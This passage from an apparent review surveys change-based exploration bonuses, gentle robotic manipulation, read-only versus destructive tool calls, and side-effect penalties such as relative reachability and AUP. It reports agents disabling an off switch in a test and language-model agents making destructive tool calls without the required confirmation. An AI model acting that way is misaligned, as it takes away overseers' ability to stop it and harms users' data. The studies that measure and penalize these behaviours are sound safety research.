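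For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues say that the method makes an agent safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that actions taken without a motive to affect it are unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives clumsy handling. A vase on a narrow shelf is unstable, because a robot with no interest in what is inside it can still knock it over while hurrying to the window.

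## Rewards written to pay for change: doors and keys in MiniGrid

A path-specific objective removes an agent's motive to open, move or break an object. Other designers use change-based bonuses to strengthen that motive. In many tasks, the agent has to pick up a key or open a door before it can earn any task reward, and an agent that only wanders and looks around may never try.

Most of the experiments use MiniGrid, a set of small puzzles on a grid of tiles. A tile can hold a wall, door, key, ball, box or goal. The agent can turn left or right, move forward, pick up an object, drop it, or *toggle* whatever is in front of it, which opens or closes a door or opens a box. It sees a seven-by-seven area of tiles ahead of it, but not through walls or closed doors. Most of the puzzles have a new layout in every episode, so the agent can't memorize a route. MiniGrid is useful for comparing looking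 around with changing the world, because turning and walking move only the agent, while the other actions affect objects.

### The distance between two moments

Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020), in *RIDE* (short for Rewarding Impact-Driven Exploration), start from the same kind of learned features as the Intrinsic Curiosity Module. But where the curiosity module rewards errors in predicting the next features, RIDE rewards the distance between the features before and after the action:

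r_intrinsic = ‖φ(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ)‖ / √N_ep(sₜ₊₁)

N_ep is the number of times the agent has been in the new state during the current episode. The bonus doesn't require surprise, so an agent that has opened a thousand doors and can predict exactly what will happen still gets a bonus for opening the next one.

The count keeps the agent from repeating a single change, because opening the same door for the hundredth time earns only a tenth of the original bonus. When Raileanu and Rocktäschel removed the count, their agent learned to go back and forth between two states with very different features. In a maze of twelve rooms, it never visited more than about ten states per episode, while the agent with the count reached about 100.

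Opening and closing one door repeatedly is harmless, but the count makes it a poor source of reward, so the agent has to find other things to change. This helps exploration, but the agent may damage objects along the way. The count does little to protect a vase, for example, because a vase breaks only once.

RIDE's agent trained without any task reward on ten-room mazes that changed every episode. After 50 million frames, it reached all ten rooms. Agents with a count-based bonus, random network distillation and the curiosity module got only as far as the fourth, third and second rooms, respectively.

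### What each bonus pays for opening a door

Raileanu and Rocktäschel also trained agents on mazes of seven rooms connected by closed doors. They then recorded the average bonus for each kind of action over 100 episodes in one such maze:

| Bonus | Opening a door | Turning | Moving forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIDE | 0.0490 | 0.0071 | 0.0181 |
| Random network distillation | 0.0032 | 0.0031 | 0.0026 |
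| Intrinsic Curiosity Module | 0.0055 | 0.0052 | 0.0056 |

Each method has its own scale, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. RIDE rewards opening a door almost seven times as much as turning and 2.7 times as much as moving forward. Random network distillation rewards opening a door only 3% more than turning. The curiosity module rewards it 6% more than turning and slightly less than moving forward. This is direct evidence that surprise bonuses in these mazes barely distinguish altering something from looking around.

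The table describes agents that had already learned to solve the mazes, so opening a door no longer surprised them much. An agent that has never opened a door might well get a larger surprise bonus for its first one, so the table doesn't contradict OpenAI's report that curious agents find new objects especially rewarding.

RIDE's bonus for doors also combines two kinds of novelty, because opening a door both moves the door and reveals part of the next room. The table doesn't separate the rewards for these two effects.

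Results from a harder maze, where the agent has to find keys in boxes and move balls out of the way, suggest that the agent's view affects the reward. RIDE's average reward was 0.0005 for opening a door, 0.0004 for picking up a key or a ball, and 0.0003 for other actions such as walking and turning. Picking up a key reveals little, and its reward was only about a third higher than that for other actions. Raileanu and Rocktäschel say that RIDE rewards these interactions significantly, but the figures are rounded to one digit, so it is hard to tell how large the difference is. The corresponding rewards from random network distillation were 0.0034 for a door, 0.0026 for a key and 0.0025 for other actions.

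### A ball that changes colour

Raileanu and Rocktäschel added their own noisy television to the seven-room maze, a ball that takes on a random colour whenever the agent uses a particular action, much like the television with a remote control. RIDE still worked well, but the agent with the curiosity module did worse because it was attracted to the ball, and the agent with a count-based bonus took longer to learn.

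The paper's explanation is that RIDE's features aren't trained to represent things the agent can't influence. But the agent does influence this ball, and the ball distracted the curiosity module's agent even though that module learns its features in the same way.

RIDE's count probably helped more. MiniGrid has six colours, so the agent can produce only six versions of the scene from any one spot. After 24 changes, it has seen each version about four times, so the bonus has fallen by half. The count wouldn't reduce the bonus for a television that never showed the same picture twice.

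### Counting changes

A large change isn't always an important one. In the gridworld example from Parisi and colleagues, walking changed the agent's observation more than picking up a key did. Their own method, C-BET (Change-Based Exploration Transfer), therefore rewards rare changes instead of large ones:

r_intrinsic = 1 / (N(s′) + N(c))

Here s′ is the new state, c is the change that led to it, and N is the number of times the agent has met each. The agent calculates c by subtracting the view before the action from the view after it. Both views are panoramas of four pictures, always starting from north, so turning on the spot gives a change of zero.

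Because the two counts are added in the denominator, the bonus is high only if both are low. Suppose a robot has turned on the spot 1,000 times and then turns towards a window it has never looked through. The view is new, so N(s′) is 1, but the change is zero, as it was on every earlier turn. The count for that change is therefore about 1,000, and the bonus is about 0.001. If the robot breaks a vase for the first time, both counts are 1 and the bonus is 0.5. An ordinary count-based bonus of 1/√N would be 1 in either case, but C-BET gives a bonus about 500 times as large for the vase as for the window.

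The agent also forgets what it has counted, with a one in 1,000 chance at each step that a count restarts from zero. Parisi and colleagues added these resets because they first train the agent with no task reward, so any behaviour would be equally good once the bonus had faded to nothing. In a set of simple mazes, agents trained without resets ended up acting almost at random. But a fading bonus might be preferable when the changes it rewards are harmful, such as breaking vases.

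After this training, the exploration policy has a fixed influence on the agent's choices in new tasks. A robot that learned to handle everything in one house would therefore start with the same habit in the next.

Parisi and colleagues measured this habit by counting *unique interactions*, meaning pick-ups, drops and toggles that produce a change not seen before. Repeatedly picking up and dropping the same key in the same place counts as only two. They trained agents on three MiniGrid environments and tested them on ten, seven of them new. C-BET's agent had the most unique interactions and was the only one to succeed in all ten environments. The count-based agent came second, but it succeeded mainly in environments like those it had trained on. Agents using RIDE, the curiosity module or random network distillation did little better than a random policy.

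RIDE's poor result is surprising after its success in the ten-room mazes. Raileanu and Rocktäschel found that its bonus stayed well above the other bonuses even after 100 million frames, but Parisi and colleagues saw it decay quickly during training without a task.

In a further comparison, the count-based agent had the same resets as C-BET. Before receiving any task reward, C-BET's agents completed 34% of the test tasks, compared with 28% for agents that counted only states and 18% for agents that counted only changes. These figures are averages over three choices of training environment. Counting states comes fairly close to C-BET because the agent often has to open a door to reach a new state.

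Parisi and colleagues also trained agents with the colour-changing ball, which unexpectedly raised the count-based agent's success rate on the test tasks from 10% to 18%. Without the ball, this agent spent 29% of its actions on toggling, mostly a waste of time in mazes with only unlocked doors. With the ball, it spent only 7% on toggling and 22% on changing the colour, up from 6%. C-BET's agent toggled about a quarter of the time with or without the ball. A trivial distraction can evidently keep a curious agent away from the doors, as the leaves outside the window kept the robot away from the vase, but it had much less effect on the agent with a bonus for change.

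### Actions that seldom work

In *Don't Do What Doesn't Matter* (2021), Seurin, Strub and colleagues proposed a bonus that depends on which action the agent takes. Turning nearly always has an effect, but picking something up works only if there is an object in front of the agent. Their method, DoWhaM, rewards the agent for succeeding with actions that usually fail.

For each action a, the agent records U(a), the number of times it has used the action, and E(a), the number of times the action was effective. The bonus is

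B(a) = (η^(1 − E(a)/U(a)) − 1) / (η − 1)

where η is a constant that sets how strongly the bonus favours rare successes. The agent receives B(a)/√N_ep(s′) if the action changed the state, and nothing otherwise. With η = 10, an action that works every time earns 0, one that works 80% of the time earns 0.06, and one that works 10% of the time earns 0.77, before division by the count.

The definition of an effective action is close to that of a side effect. Seurin and colleagues call an action effective if the new state differs from what it would have been had the agent done nothing. Impact penalties use the same inaction baseline, but to decide when to penalize the agent rather than reward it. In practice, their formula checks only whether the state changed, which gives the same result in a world where nothing moves by itself.

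The agent can earn very little of this bonus by looking around, since turning almost always changes its view. Suppose a household robot has a "push" action that usually hits nothing. Its first successful push would earn almost the full bonus, whether it moved a chair or knocked over a vase. But the bonus shrinks as the robot becomes more skilful. Once half of its pushes succeed, each success earns only 0.24.

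Seurin and colleagues trained agents with no task reward in an environment where a ball lies behind a locked door. The DoWhaM agent picked up the key, entered the locked room and took the ball in 7% of episodes. Agents trained with a count-based bonus, random network distillation or RIDE did so in less than 0.6%. These other agents also tried to pick up, drop and toggle things, but seldom when an object was in front of them.

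In another test, the agent started among floor tiles whose colours changed every episode, with two boxes, a hidden key and a locked door further on. DoWhaM's agent went straight to the boxes and the key, while the other three stayed in the coloured area. Although RIDE was designed to reward impact, it kept its agent among the new colours. In a room with keys, balls and boxes in the corners, the RIDE agent also stayed near the centre and seldom reached the objects. These results are consistent with the table of bonuses for opening doors, since a bonus can be large for opening a door in front of the agent without drawing it to objects across the room.

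An agent rewarded for handling objects might never leave a room full of them. Seurin and colleagues call this the *ball pit* problem and tested for it by adding more and more objects to a series of rooms. Every agent did worse as the clutter grew, but only DoWhaM's still reached the exit consistently in the most cluttered version. Noise is a greater problem for DoWhaM than clutter. If a television flickers in the agent's view, even an action with no effect appears to have changed the state, so the method can no longer distinguish the actions that work from those that don't.

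### When nothing can be moved

A bonus for change doesn't always reward altering the world. Parisi and colleagues also tested C-BET in Habitat, a simulator with realistic apartments, offices and hotel rooms. The agent can only move forward 25 centimetres or turn 10 degrees left or right. It can't open, push or break anything, so it can change only its own view. By the window-and-vase test, the bonus here rewards observation-seeking novelty, although the same formula rewarded the agent for handling keys.

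C-BET also worked well as a reward for looking around. After two million steps of training in one apartment, its agent had covered about twice as much of the apartment as agents with a count-based bonus, random network distillation, RIDE or the curiosity module. In new scenes, it visited more than twice as many positions in a 500-step episode as any of them, and in many scenes the other agents did worse than a random policy. The panorama probably helped, because turning on the spot earns so little that the agent has to keep walking to get a new view.

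The choice of camera matters in MiniGrid too. Parisi and colleagues rewarded only rare changes, to encourage the agent to alter things, but measuring those changes in the agent's forward view rewarded it for turning instead. The agent spent 70% of its actions turning and only 5% picking up, dropping and toggling. When the same bonus used the panorama, the agent spent 21% of its actions turning and 20% handling objects.

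The same issue arises with agents that use computers. In *ScreenExplorer*, Niu, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to explore a Linux desktop with mouse and keyboard. Part of its reward is 1 minus the similarity between the screens before and after an action. Other parts reward the variety of screens over a whole session and errors in predicting the next screen. The model's average score on a measure of screen variety rose from 0.21 to 0.51. Without the reward for prediction errors, the model struggled to learn to use the computer at all.

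Opening a video site replaces most of the screen, while deleting a file may remove a single icon. A reward for change on the screen would therefore usually be larger for opening the video site, even though deleting the file matters much more to the owner. Niu and colleagues saw agents get stuck on endlessly new content, such as the first news item or video sites. They suggest also comparing states using information from the operating system, such as which processes are running. This would capture more of what the agent does to the computer, but it would also reward the agent for changes that don't appear on the screen.

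A designer who wants an agent to touch things can reward contact directly. *ContactExplorer* (2026) does this for robot hands by counting which fingers have touched which parts of an object. It argues that a bonus for new distances between hand and object may not lead to physical interaction, because the agent can earn it by moving the hand through the air.

### Change-based rewards in newer agents

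C-BET's early results used IMPALA, a learning algorithm that has no model of its environment. Ferrao and Cunha (2025), in *World Model Agents with Change-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, added C-BET's bonus to DreamerV3, an agent that learns such a model and practises in it. They tested it in Crafter, a survival game where the agent gathers resources and makes tools, and in Unlock, a MiniGrid task where it has to find a key and unlock a door.

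Over five runs each, the bonus modestly improved DreamerV3's score in Crafter, but in MiniGrid it lowered the score and made it much more variable. This is odd, because finding a key and opening a door are the sort of rare changes C-BET rewards. Ferrao and Cunha suggest that the behaviour the bonus encourages in DreamerV3 doesn't match the task.

They also trained DreamerV3 on the bonus alone for a million steps in a similar environment with a key and a door, then gave it the Unlock task. It scored close to zero for the first 200,000 steps, worse than IMPALA, but later overtook it. The researchers could run each transfer experiment only once, so this result may not be typical. Even so, an agent that has learned to seek change may not apply that habit immediately when given a task.

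In *Minding Motivation*, Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025) asked how much a bonus changes an agent's behaviour after training. They compared agents without a bonus to agents with a count-based bonus, the curiosity module, or *maximum entropy*, which rewards the agent for keeping its choice of action unpredictable. None of these bonuses directly rewards the agent for changing its environment, but all the agents had to learn tasks in MiniGrid, some of which involve doors and keys.

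The bonuses helped most when the task reward was hard to find. In a large room with a locked door, the count-based agent learned the task in four out of ten runs, while agents with either of the other two bonuses, or with none, never learned it. This fits with *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni, 2025), which found that counting states led to the best exploration in MiniGrid when the agent received a simple grid of numbers, but did much worse with colour images. But in a map of four open rooms, all three bonuses lowered the average task reward, apparently because they distracted the agent from the goal.

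To compare final behaviour, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues recorded how often each agent stood on each tile. Their measure of divergence is 0 if two agents divide their time between tiles in the same way, and 2 if they never stand on the same tile. These are the differences from the agent without a bonus:

| Bonus | Small room with a locked door | Empty room | Four rooms | Red and blue doors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
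| Count-based | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Intrinsic Curiosity Module | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.99 |

Half of each divergence is the share of time that the two agents spend on different tiles, so 0.40 means 20% of steps and 0.99 means about 50%. Some of this difference may be ordinary variation between training runs, which wasn't measured because the comparison doesn't include two agents trained separately without a bonus.

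The study also tested *generalized reward matching*, a correction that adjusts the bonus so that the best policy for the task remains the best policy overall. In theory, an agent with this correction should behave as it would without a bonus. The divergence was still between 0.32 and 0.79, because the guarantee applies to ideal policies and these agents had limited training.

Villalobos-Arias and colleagues conclude that the side effects of a bonus may be less undesirable than other researchers suggest, since some agents with a bonus took more efficient routes than the agent without one. But they use "side effects" to mean effects on how well the agent does its task. Their measure records only the agent's position, so it would hardly change if the agent broke a vase on the way.

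### Harmful objects and undesirable impact

Raileanu and Rocktäschel, who designed RIDE, warn that its bonus may attract an agent to actions that greatly change the environment even when those actions are undesirable. They tested this in a MiniGrid environment with moving obstacles, where a collision subtracts 1 point and ends the episode. Chasing the obstacles would have earned a large bonus, but the agent learned to avoid them and reach its goal.

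This shows that a task reward can outweigh a bonus for change if it includes a penalty for the harm. The RIDE agent had a reason to avoid the obstacles only because someone had added a penalty for hitting them, which nobody had done for the vase in the robot's way. Raileanu and Rocktäschel leave algorithms that distinguish desirable from undesirable impact to future work.

Parisi and colleagues give a similar warning about C-BET. An environment may contain dangerous states or harmful objects that the agent should avoid but that would have attracted its curiosity during training. They add that self-driving cars can't be allowed to run over pedestrians out of curiosity. If exploration conflicts with a later task, they suggest gradually reducing the influence of the exploration policy. But this influence is strongest when the agent first enters a new environment, before anything there has been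 broken.

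## Learning that requires touching: robots and physical experiments

A bonus for change rewards an agent for handling objects whether or not it learns anything from them. But sometimes an agent has to handle an object to learn about it. For example, a robot can't tell by sight which of two identical-looking closed boxes is heavier.

### The lamp and the fan

Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, distinguish between seeing and doing. p(y | x) is the probability of y when an agent sees that x is true, and p(y | do(x)) is the probability of y when the agent makes x true. The two can differ because of *confounding*, in which something unobserved causes both x and y. For example, students who spend the least time on problem sets tend to get the highest grades, but a struggling student shouldn't therefore study less. Students with more aptitude probably finish sooner and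 score higher. Lange and Kording point out that more data of the same kind doesn't solve this problem.

Suppose a robot looks through a workshop window once an hour and records whether a lamp and a fan are on:

| | Fan on | Fan off |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp on | 40% | 10% |
| Lamp off | 10% | 40% |

Perhaps the lamp is on half the time and controls the fan, which matches it with a probability of 80%. Or perhaps the fan is on half the time and controls the lamp, which matches it with the same probability. Both explanations predict exactly this table, so the robot can't find out which is right by looking, however often it looks.

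The robot can find out which device controls the other by flicking the lamp's switch. If the lamp controls the fan, p(fan on | do(lamp on)) is 0.8. If the fan controls the lamp, the switch has no effect on the fan, and the probability is 0.5. For a robot that considers both explanations equally likely, the first flick has an expected information gain of about 0.07 bits, while another look through the window has none. If the fan matches the lamp after 16 of 20 flicks, that result is about 47 times as likely if the lamp controls the fan as it is if the fan controls the lamp.

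A robot can learn more by watching than this table suggests. If it watches continuously and the lamp always comes on just before the fan, the fan probably isn't causing the lamp to come on. The robot can also learn by watching someone else use the switch, as long as the person's reasons for using it have nothing to do with the fan. An owner who turns on both the lamp and the fan at the start of work would produce the same misleading pattern.

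If the robot uses the switch, it can return the lamp to its earlier setting. By the window-and-vase test, a reward for learning how the lamp works therefore counts as a reward for observation-seeking novelty.

### Blocks to poke and towers to knock down

In *Learning to Perform Physics Experiments via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Denil, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) trained simulated agents to answer questions that they couldn't settle by looking. The agents could experiment for as long as they liked, up to a time limit, before answering. They received a positive reward for a correct answer and a negative reward for a wrong or late one, with no curiosity bonus.

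In one environment, the agent had to identify the heaviest of four blocks. The blocks were the same size, and the researchers gave them new random masses in every episode, so the agent couldn't judge their masses by sight. At each step, the agent either applied a fixed vertical force to one block or gave its answer. In the easiest version, the heavy block had an average mass of 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the others averaged 0.09. In the hardest, the averages were 0.75 and 0.25.

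The discount factor determines how much the value of a correct answer falls while an agent gathers information. Ten more steps reduce that value by about 40% at γ = 0.95 and by about 10% at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.95, agents in the easiest version stopped as soon as they found a heavy block, which takes about two pokes on average. In the hardest version, they usually poked all four blocks before answering. At γ = 0.99, agents tended to take longer when the two heaviest blocks were close in mass.

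In the other environment, the agent faced a tower of five blocks. Invisible bonds joined some of them, and the agent had to say how many separate pieces there were. It could push individual blocks or, in another version, hit the tower with a large ball. The trained agents answered almost perfectly. They had learned to wait for the result instead of counting steps. With shorter time steps, they took more steps, so they waited about the same time for the tower to fall over most of the range tested.

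Denil and colleagues also replaced the agents' chosen pokes with random ones, while letting the agents decide when to answer and what to say. Accuracy fell in both environments, so the agents had learned which experiments to perform. A robot that chooses its experiments well may need to disturb fewer things.

The agents had to act because nothing else moved the blocks. Denil and colleagues note that people can infer mass from films of moving objects, so a robot might also learn which box is heavier by watching its owner lift them. Without such help, the tower agent had to make a lasting change. It could only push blocks sideways, so it couldn't rebuild the tower after knocking it down. It also had no reason to look for a gentler test, because the reward didn't depend on the state of the tower.

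### A penalty on sudden force

Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did give a robot hand a reason to be gentle. They penalized what they call "impact", but they meant physical force, not side effects in general. For each fingertip, impact is the increase in the force f it senses from one time step to the next:

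m = max(0, fₜ₊₁ − fₜ)

The researchers didn't simply limit the strength of the motors, because some tasks, such as hammering a nail, need a brief strong force. Instead, they subtracted a penalty that grows slowly for light contact and faster for hard contact:

r_force = −(1 − a(m)) · m, where a(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(2(m − 2)))

Here a(m) is the *acceptability* of the impact. It is 0.88 for an increase of 1 newton (N), roughly the weight of a small apple, and 0.02 for an increase of 4 N. Suppose the hand has to push a heavy object with 20 N. It loses 20 points if it applies all the force in one step, but only about 2.4 points in total if it adds 1 N per step, which takes one second at its rate of 20 steps per second.

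With only the task reward and this penalty, the hand learned to avoid touching anything, because it was penalized before it completed the task. Huang and colleagues therefore added a curiosity bonus and compared two versions.

The first, *dynamics-based surprise*, is a prediction-error bonus. One group of five neural networks predicts the hand's next joint positions, a second group predicts its joint speeds, and a third predicts its touch readings. The bonus is the surprisal of what actually happens, given these predictions. The hand can move in 24 independent ways, so it can produce a lot that is hard to predict even when it doesn't touch the block.

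The second, *penalty-based surprise*, makes the hand curious about the force penalty itself. Five other networks predict the penalty, and the hand can earn a bonus only when it touches something hard enough to incur one. If the bonus were simply the surprisal, the hand could earn it with an unexpectedly violent blow. The researchers therefore chose the bonus so that, together with the penalty, it comes to

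r_force + r_intrinsic = w · surprisal + (1 − w) · r_force

The weight w is close to 1 for small penalties and close to 0 for large ones. With one of the settings they tested, and a surprisal of 1, the formula gives these rewards for contact by a single fingertip:

| Sudden increase in force | Penalty alone | Weight on surprise | Penalty and bonus together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 N | −0.12 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
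| 2 N | −1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 3 N | −2.64 | 0.22 | −1.85 |
| 4 N | −3.93 | 0.02 | −3.83 |

The hand earns a net reward for an unfamiliar light touch but a net penalty for a hard one. At 4 N, the surprisal would have to exceed 180 for the net reward to be positive.

### How gently the hand learned

The researchers first let a simulated hand explore with no task. With dynamics-based surprise and no penalty, the largest impact in each run was typically between 5 and 15 N. With the penalty, it was between 0 and 5 N for both dynamics-based and penalty-based surprise. But the hand with dynamics-based surprise mostly tried unusual positions and touched little, while the hand with penalty-based surprise made more gentle contact.

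The next task was to press a block with more than 5 N. With only the task reward, the hand learned quickly but struck the block hard. With the penalty and no bonus, it never learned, and adding dynamics-based surprise didn't help. With penalty-based surprise, it learned as quickly as with the task reward alone and kept impacts low.

The last task used a fragile block that broke if the force increased by more than 3 N in one step, so the hand needed at least two steps to build up the force. Breaking the block subtracted 0.5 points and ended the episode, while pressing it successfully added 5. With only the task reward, the hand broke the block a few times and then avoided it. Adding the penalty made the task easier to learn, and the hand learned faster with penalty-based surprise than with dynamics-based surprise.

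Huang and colleagues repeated both tasks on a real hand with a foam block. Penalty-based surprise again worked best, and the agent that used it learned the fragile task most consistently. Agents with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module sometimes hit the block with more than 5 N and didn't reliably solve either task. The paper shows success only as learning curves, with no percentages, and the real hand had only three training runs per method. The pattern held in both the simulated and real hands, but it comes from pressing a single block.

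Gentle contact can still cause serious side effects. A robot could slide a vase off a shelf with a slowly increasing push, and the force penalty wouldn't count the crash because the impact wouldn't reach the robot's fingertips. Pressing a freezer's off switch with 1 N would incur a penalty of 0.12 points, however much food spoiled. The same penalty would also apply to a robot that caught a falling vase.

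### What a ban on alteration would prevent

The fragile block shows how an agent can learn too much caution. After a few breakages, the hand trained with only the task reward stopped trying to press a block it could have pressed safely. A ban on altering anything would have kept it from trying at all. If the ban covered temporary changes, the robot couldn't flick the lamp's switch or lift the boxes. The ban might even cause damage later, since a robot that has never felt how firm a paper cup is may crush the first one it carries.

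A graded penalty can allow small tests, but only if it is low enough. Suppose the robot in the workshop earns 1 point per bit of information about the lamp and the fan. A flick earns at most about 0.07 points on average, so a penalty of 0.1 per flick has the same effect as a ban. A penalty of 0.01 allows several flicks. The designer can still deduct 5 points for breaking the lamp, a loss the robot could never recover because answering the whole question earns at most 1.

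The designer also has to know which tests are recoverable. In the table of forces, an unfamiliar touch of 2 N earns 0.76 points, so the hand would be rewarded for breaking anything that can't withstand 2 N. Huang and colleagues say that how acceptable an impact is should ideally depend on how likely it is to cause damage, which a robot could learn from experience, but they didn't have enough data on damage to do this. Collecting the data would mean breaking things, though they could be cheap ones.

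### Read-only and state-changing tool calls

Language-model agents face a similar choice when they use software tools. Wölflein, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Making Agent Tools*, call an action *read-only* if it leaves the state of the environment unchanged and *write* if it may change it. Exploration rewards don't always make this distinction. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, reward an agent for the share of listed places, objects and possible actions that it discovers, whether by looking or by trying things out.

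In *WebOperator*, Dihan, Hashem and colleagues (2025) built the distinction into how an agent explores websites. The agent considers several possible actions on each page and can go back to try another. It favours safe actions early on, such as scrolling or following a link, and puts off *destructive* ones, which change stored data and may be impossible to undo.

Before acting, the agent treats most button clicks as potentially destructive, with exceptions for labels such as "search" or "back". Afterwards, it checks the type of request the browser sent to the website. A GET request usually only retrieves data, while POST, PUT, DELETE and PATCH requests usually change it. If the action changed stored data, the agent discards its record of earlier pages, since they may have changed too, and starts searching again from the current page.

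The first check is deliberately cautious. Only about 37% of the actions it flagged were destructive, so banning every flagged action would have blocked many harmless ones. With GPT-4o, an older model, the agent completed 54.6% of the 812 tasks in WebArena, a set of simulated websites. The best earlier method of this kind completed 37.2% with the same model.

In a smaller test with 155 tasks, special handling of destructive actions and a faster way of returning to earlier pages left the success rate at 51.6%. It rose to 58.7% when the agent also chose its next action according to safety, expected reward and progress. The success rate doesn't measure how many unwanted changes the agent avoided.

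A finer scale can separate correctable changes from irreversible ones. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) divides tools into four types. *Pure* tools only calculate, *read* tools look something up, *write* tools make correctable changes, and *destructive* tools do something irreversible. Moving a calendar event is a write, but sending an email is destructive because the recipient may already have read it. The agent must read the current state before a write and ask the user before a destructive call.

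A small model with 4 billion parameters made 94 destructive calls without confirmation in 498 office tasks, although its instructions required it to ask first. After training on correct examples, it made none in the same kinds of task, but the improvement carried over only partly to unfamiliar shopping tools. Larger models also make unauthorized changes. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) found that 11 models did so in 15.2% of 2,211 test runs.

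Such rules depend on accurate labels. A Model Context Protocol blog post (2026) warns that a tool labelled read-only may still delete files. The protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, therefore treats unlabelled tools as potentially destructive, and software that follows it should not trust labels from unknown sources.

An agent can also experiment on a copy of its environment. In *Lightweight Tool Probing*, Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026) let a model try its tools in an isolated environment that reset after each trial, then gave it examples of the results during later tasks. This raised its success rate on a set of tool-use tasks from 41.75% to 49.75%. The model could learn what a state-changing call does without changing anyone's real data. A robot could likewise learn the effects of its actions in a simulator, but only those that the simulator reproduces correctly.

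Even reading can remove an option. Zhang (2026) notes in *Seen Is Set in Stone* that opening a message may send a read receipt, and that a laboratory test may use up the only sample. To test whether agents notice such effects, Zhang invented stories in which an agent can read records and then travel back in time to change something, but cannot change anything it has read. In one story, a dance troupe needs a dragon head that may have been left behind. Looking at a photo of the storage room first reduces the chance of success from 100% to 30%, because the photo will probably show the head still there, and then the agent can't go back and load it onto the van.

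In 30 such stories, Claude Sonnet 5.5 read the harmful record in 56% of attempts, GPT-6 Luna in 39%, Claude Haiku 5.5 in 28% and DeepSeek Flash in 4%. When every record carried a note that reading it could make some changes impossible, the rates for the first three fell to 1%, 6% and 3%. The note didn't identify the harmful record, so these models could mostly work out which one to avoid once prompted to consider it.

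## What impact penalties charge for looking and for touching

Labels such as "read-only" work when someone has described every tool in advance. Nobody has labelled every object in an ordinary house, so designers have looked for penalties that apply to any side effect. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's reward at each step as

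r_total = r_task − β · d(s, s′)

Here s is the actual state, s′ is the baseline state, d measures the difference between them, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalized. With a suitable β, a robot will walk around a vase to avoid breaking it, because the detour reduces its reward very little. The same robot will still break eggs to make an omelette, because the task reward is larger than the penalty.

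### Three ways to measure a change

The simplest measure is plain distance, which adds up the features that differ from the baseline:

d(s, s′) = Σⱼ |xⱼ(s) − xⱼ(s′)|

Each xⱼ is a feature of the state, such as 1 for an open door and 0 for a closed one. An open door adds 1 to the penalty, and so does a broken vase. Looking adds nothing unless the designer made the direction of the robot's camera a feature.

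*Relative reachability* measures which states the agent can still get to. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x, y) = max E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps the agent needs and the maximum is over all its policies. At γ = 0.99, the current state has a reachability of 1, a state one step away has 0.99, and a state the agent can never reach has 0. If γ is 1, the number of steps doesn't matter. The penalty is the average loss over all states in the set S:

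d(s, s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ_y max(R(s′, y) − R(s, y), 0)

The penalty takes the max of zero and each state's loss of reachability, so a state that becomes easier to reach adds nothing. A vase on its own has two states, whole and broken. Breaking it lowers the reachability of "whole" from 1 to 0, so the average loss over the two states is 0.5. If the agent can close a door in one step, opening it lowers the reachability of "closed" from 1 to 0.99, and the average loss is 0.005.

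*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) replaces the states with a set of auxiliary goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, define it with Qᵢ(s, a), the discounted reward the agent could expect on goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. With ∅ for doing nothing, the agent's reward is

r_total = r_task − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

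The division expresses the penalty as a fraction of what the agent could have achieved anyway. Suppose a goal gives a reward of 1 for every step on which the door is closed. At γ = 0.99, doing nothing has a value of 100. If the agent opens the door and closes it at the next step, it loses one step's reward and gets 99, so the penalty for opening the door is 1/100. If the goal instead rewards keeping a vase intact, breaking the vase lowers the value from 100 to 0, so the penalty is 100/100.

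These are the charges for one step, at γ = 0.99 and with λ and β set to 1, when each object is considered on its own:

| Penalty | Turning the camera | Opening a door | Breaking a vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain distance | 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Relative reachability | 0 or 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Relative reachability, γ = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| AUP, goal of keeping things as they were | 0 or 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |

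Where the table gives two values for the camera, the higher one applies if the camera's direction counts as part of the state. Relative reachability and AUP both give a penalty about a hundred times as large for the vase as for the door.

We can also apply relative reachability to the room with ten cells and three vases. The robot can reach all 80 states while every vase is whole, 40 after breaking one, 20 after two and 10 after three. With γ = 1, the three breakages therefore add 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 to the penalty, so each adds less than the one before.

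A simpler measure, unreachability, penalizes the agent only for how hard it is to get back to the baseline state itself. Krakovna and colleagues show why this isn't enough, using the box puzzle from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. If the agent pushes the box aside and then back, it ends up on the other side of the box, so it can't restore the exact baseline. It therefore gets the maximum penalty for any push and has no reason to avoid the shortest route, which pushes the box into a corner. Agents with relative reachability or AUP took the longer, safer route.

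Unlike relative reachability, AUP penalizes gains as well as losses. Turner and colleagues are concerned about cases where someone is about to switch the agent off. Doing nothing would leave the agent unable to pursue any goal, so disabling the switch is a large gain, which a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage. When Krakovna and colleagues tested this with inaction as the baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while agents also penalized for gains left it alone. But the researchers warn that penalizing gains can also keep an agent from making changes people want.

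### Doing nothing since when?

The baseline matters as much as the measure. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. The agent has to reach a goal square, which takes the same time whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. When the baseline was the starting state, agents with a relative reachability or AUP penalty took the dish off the belt, because the customer eating the sushi would irreversibly change that state.

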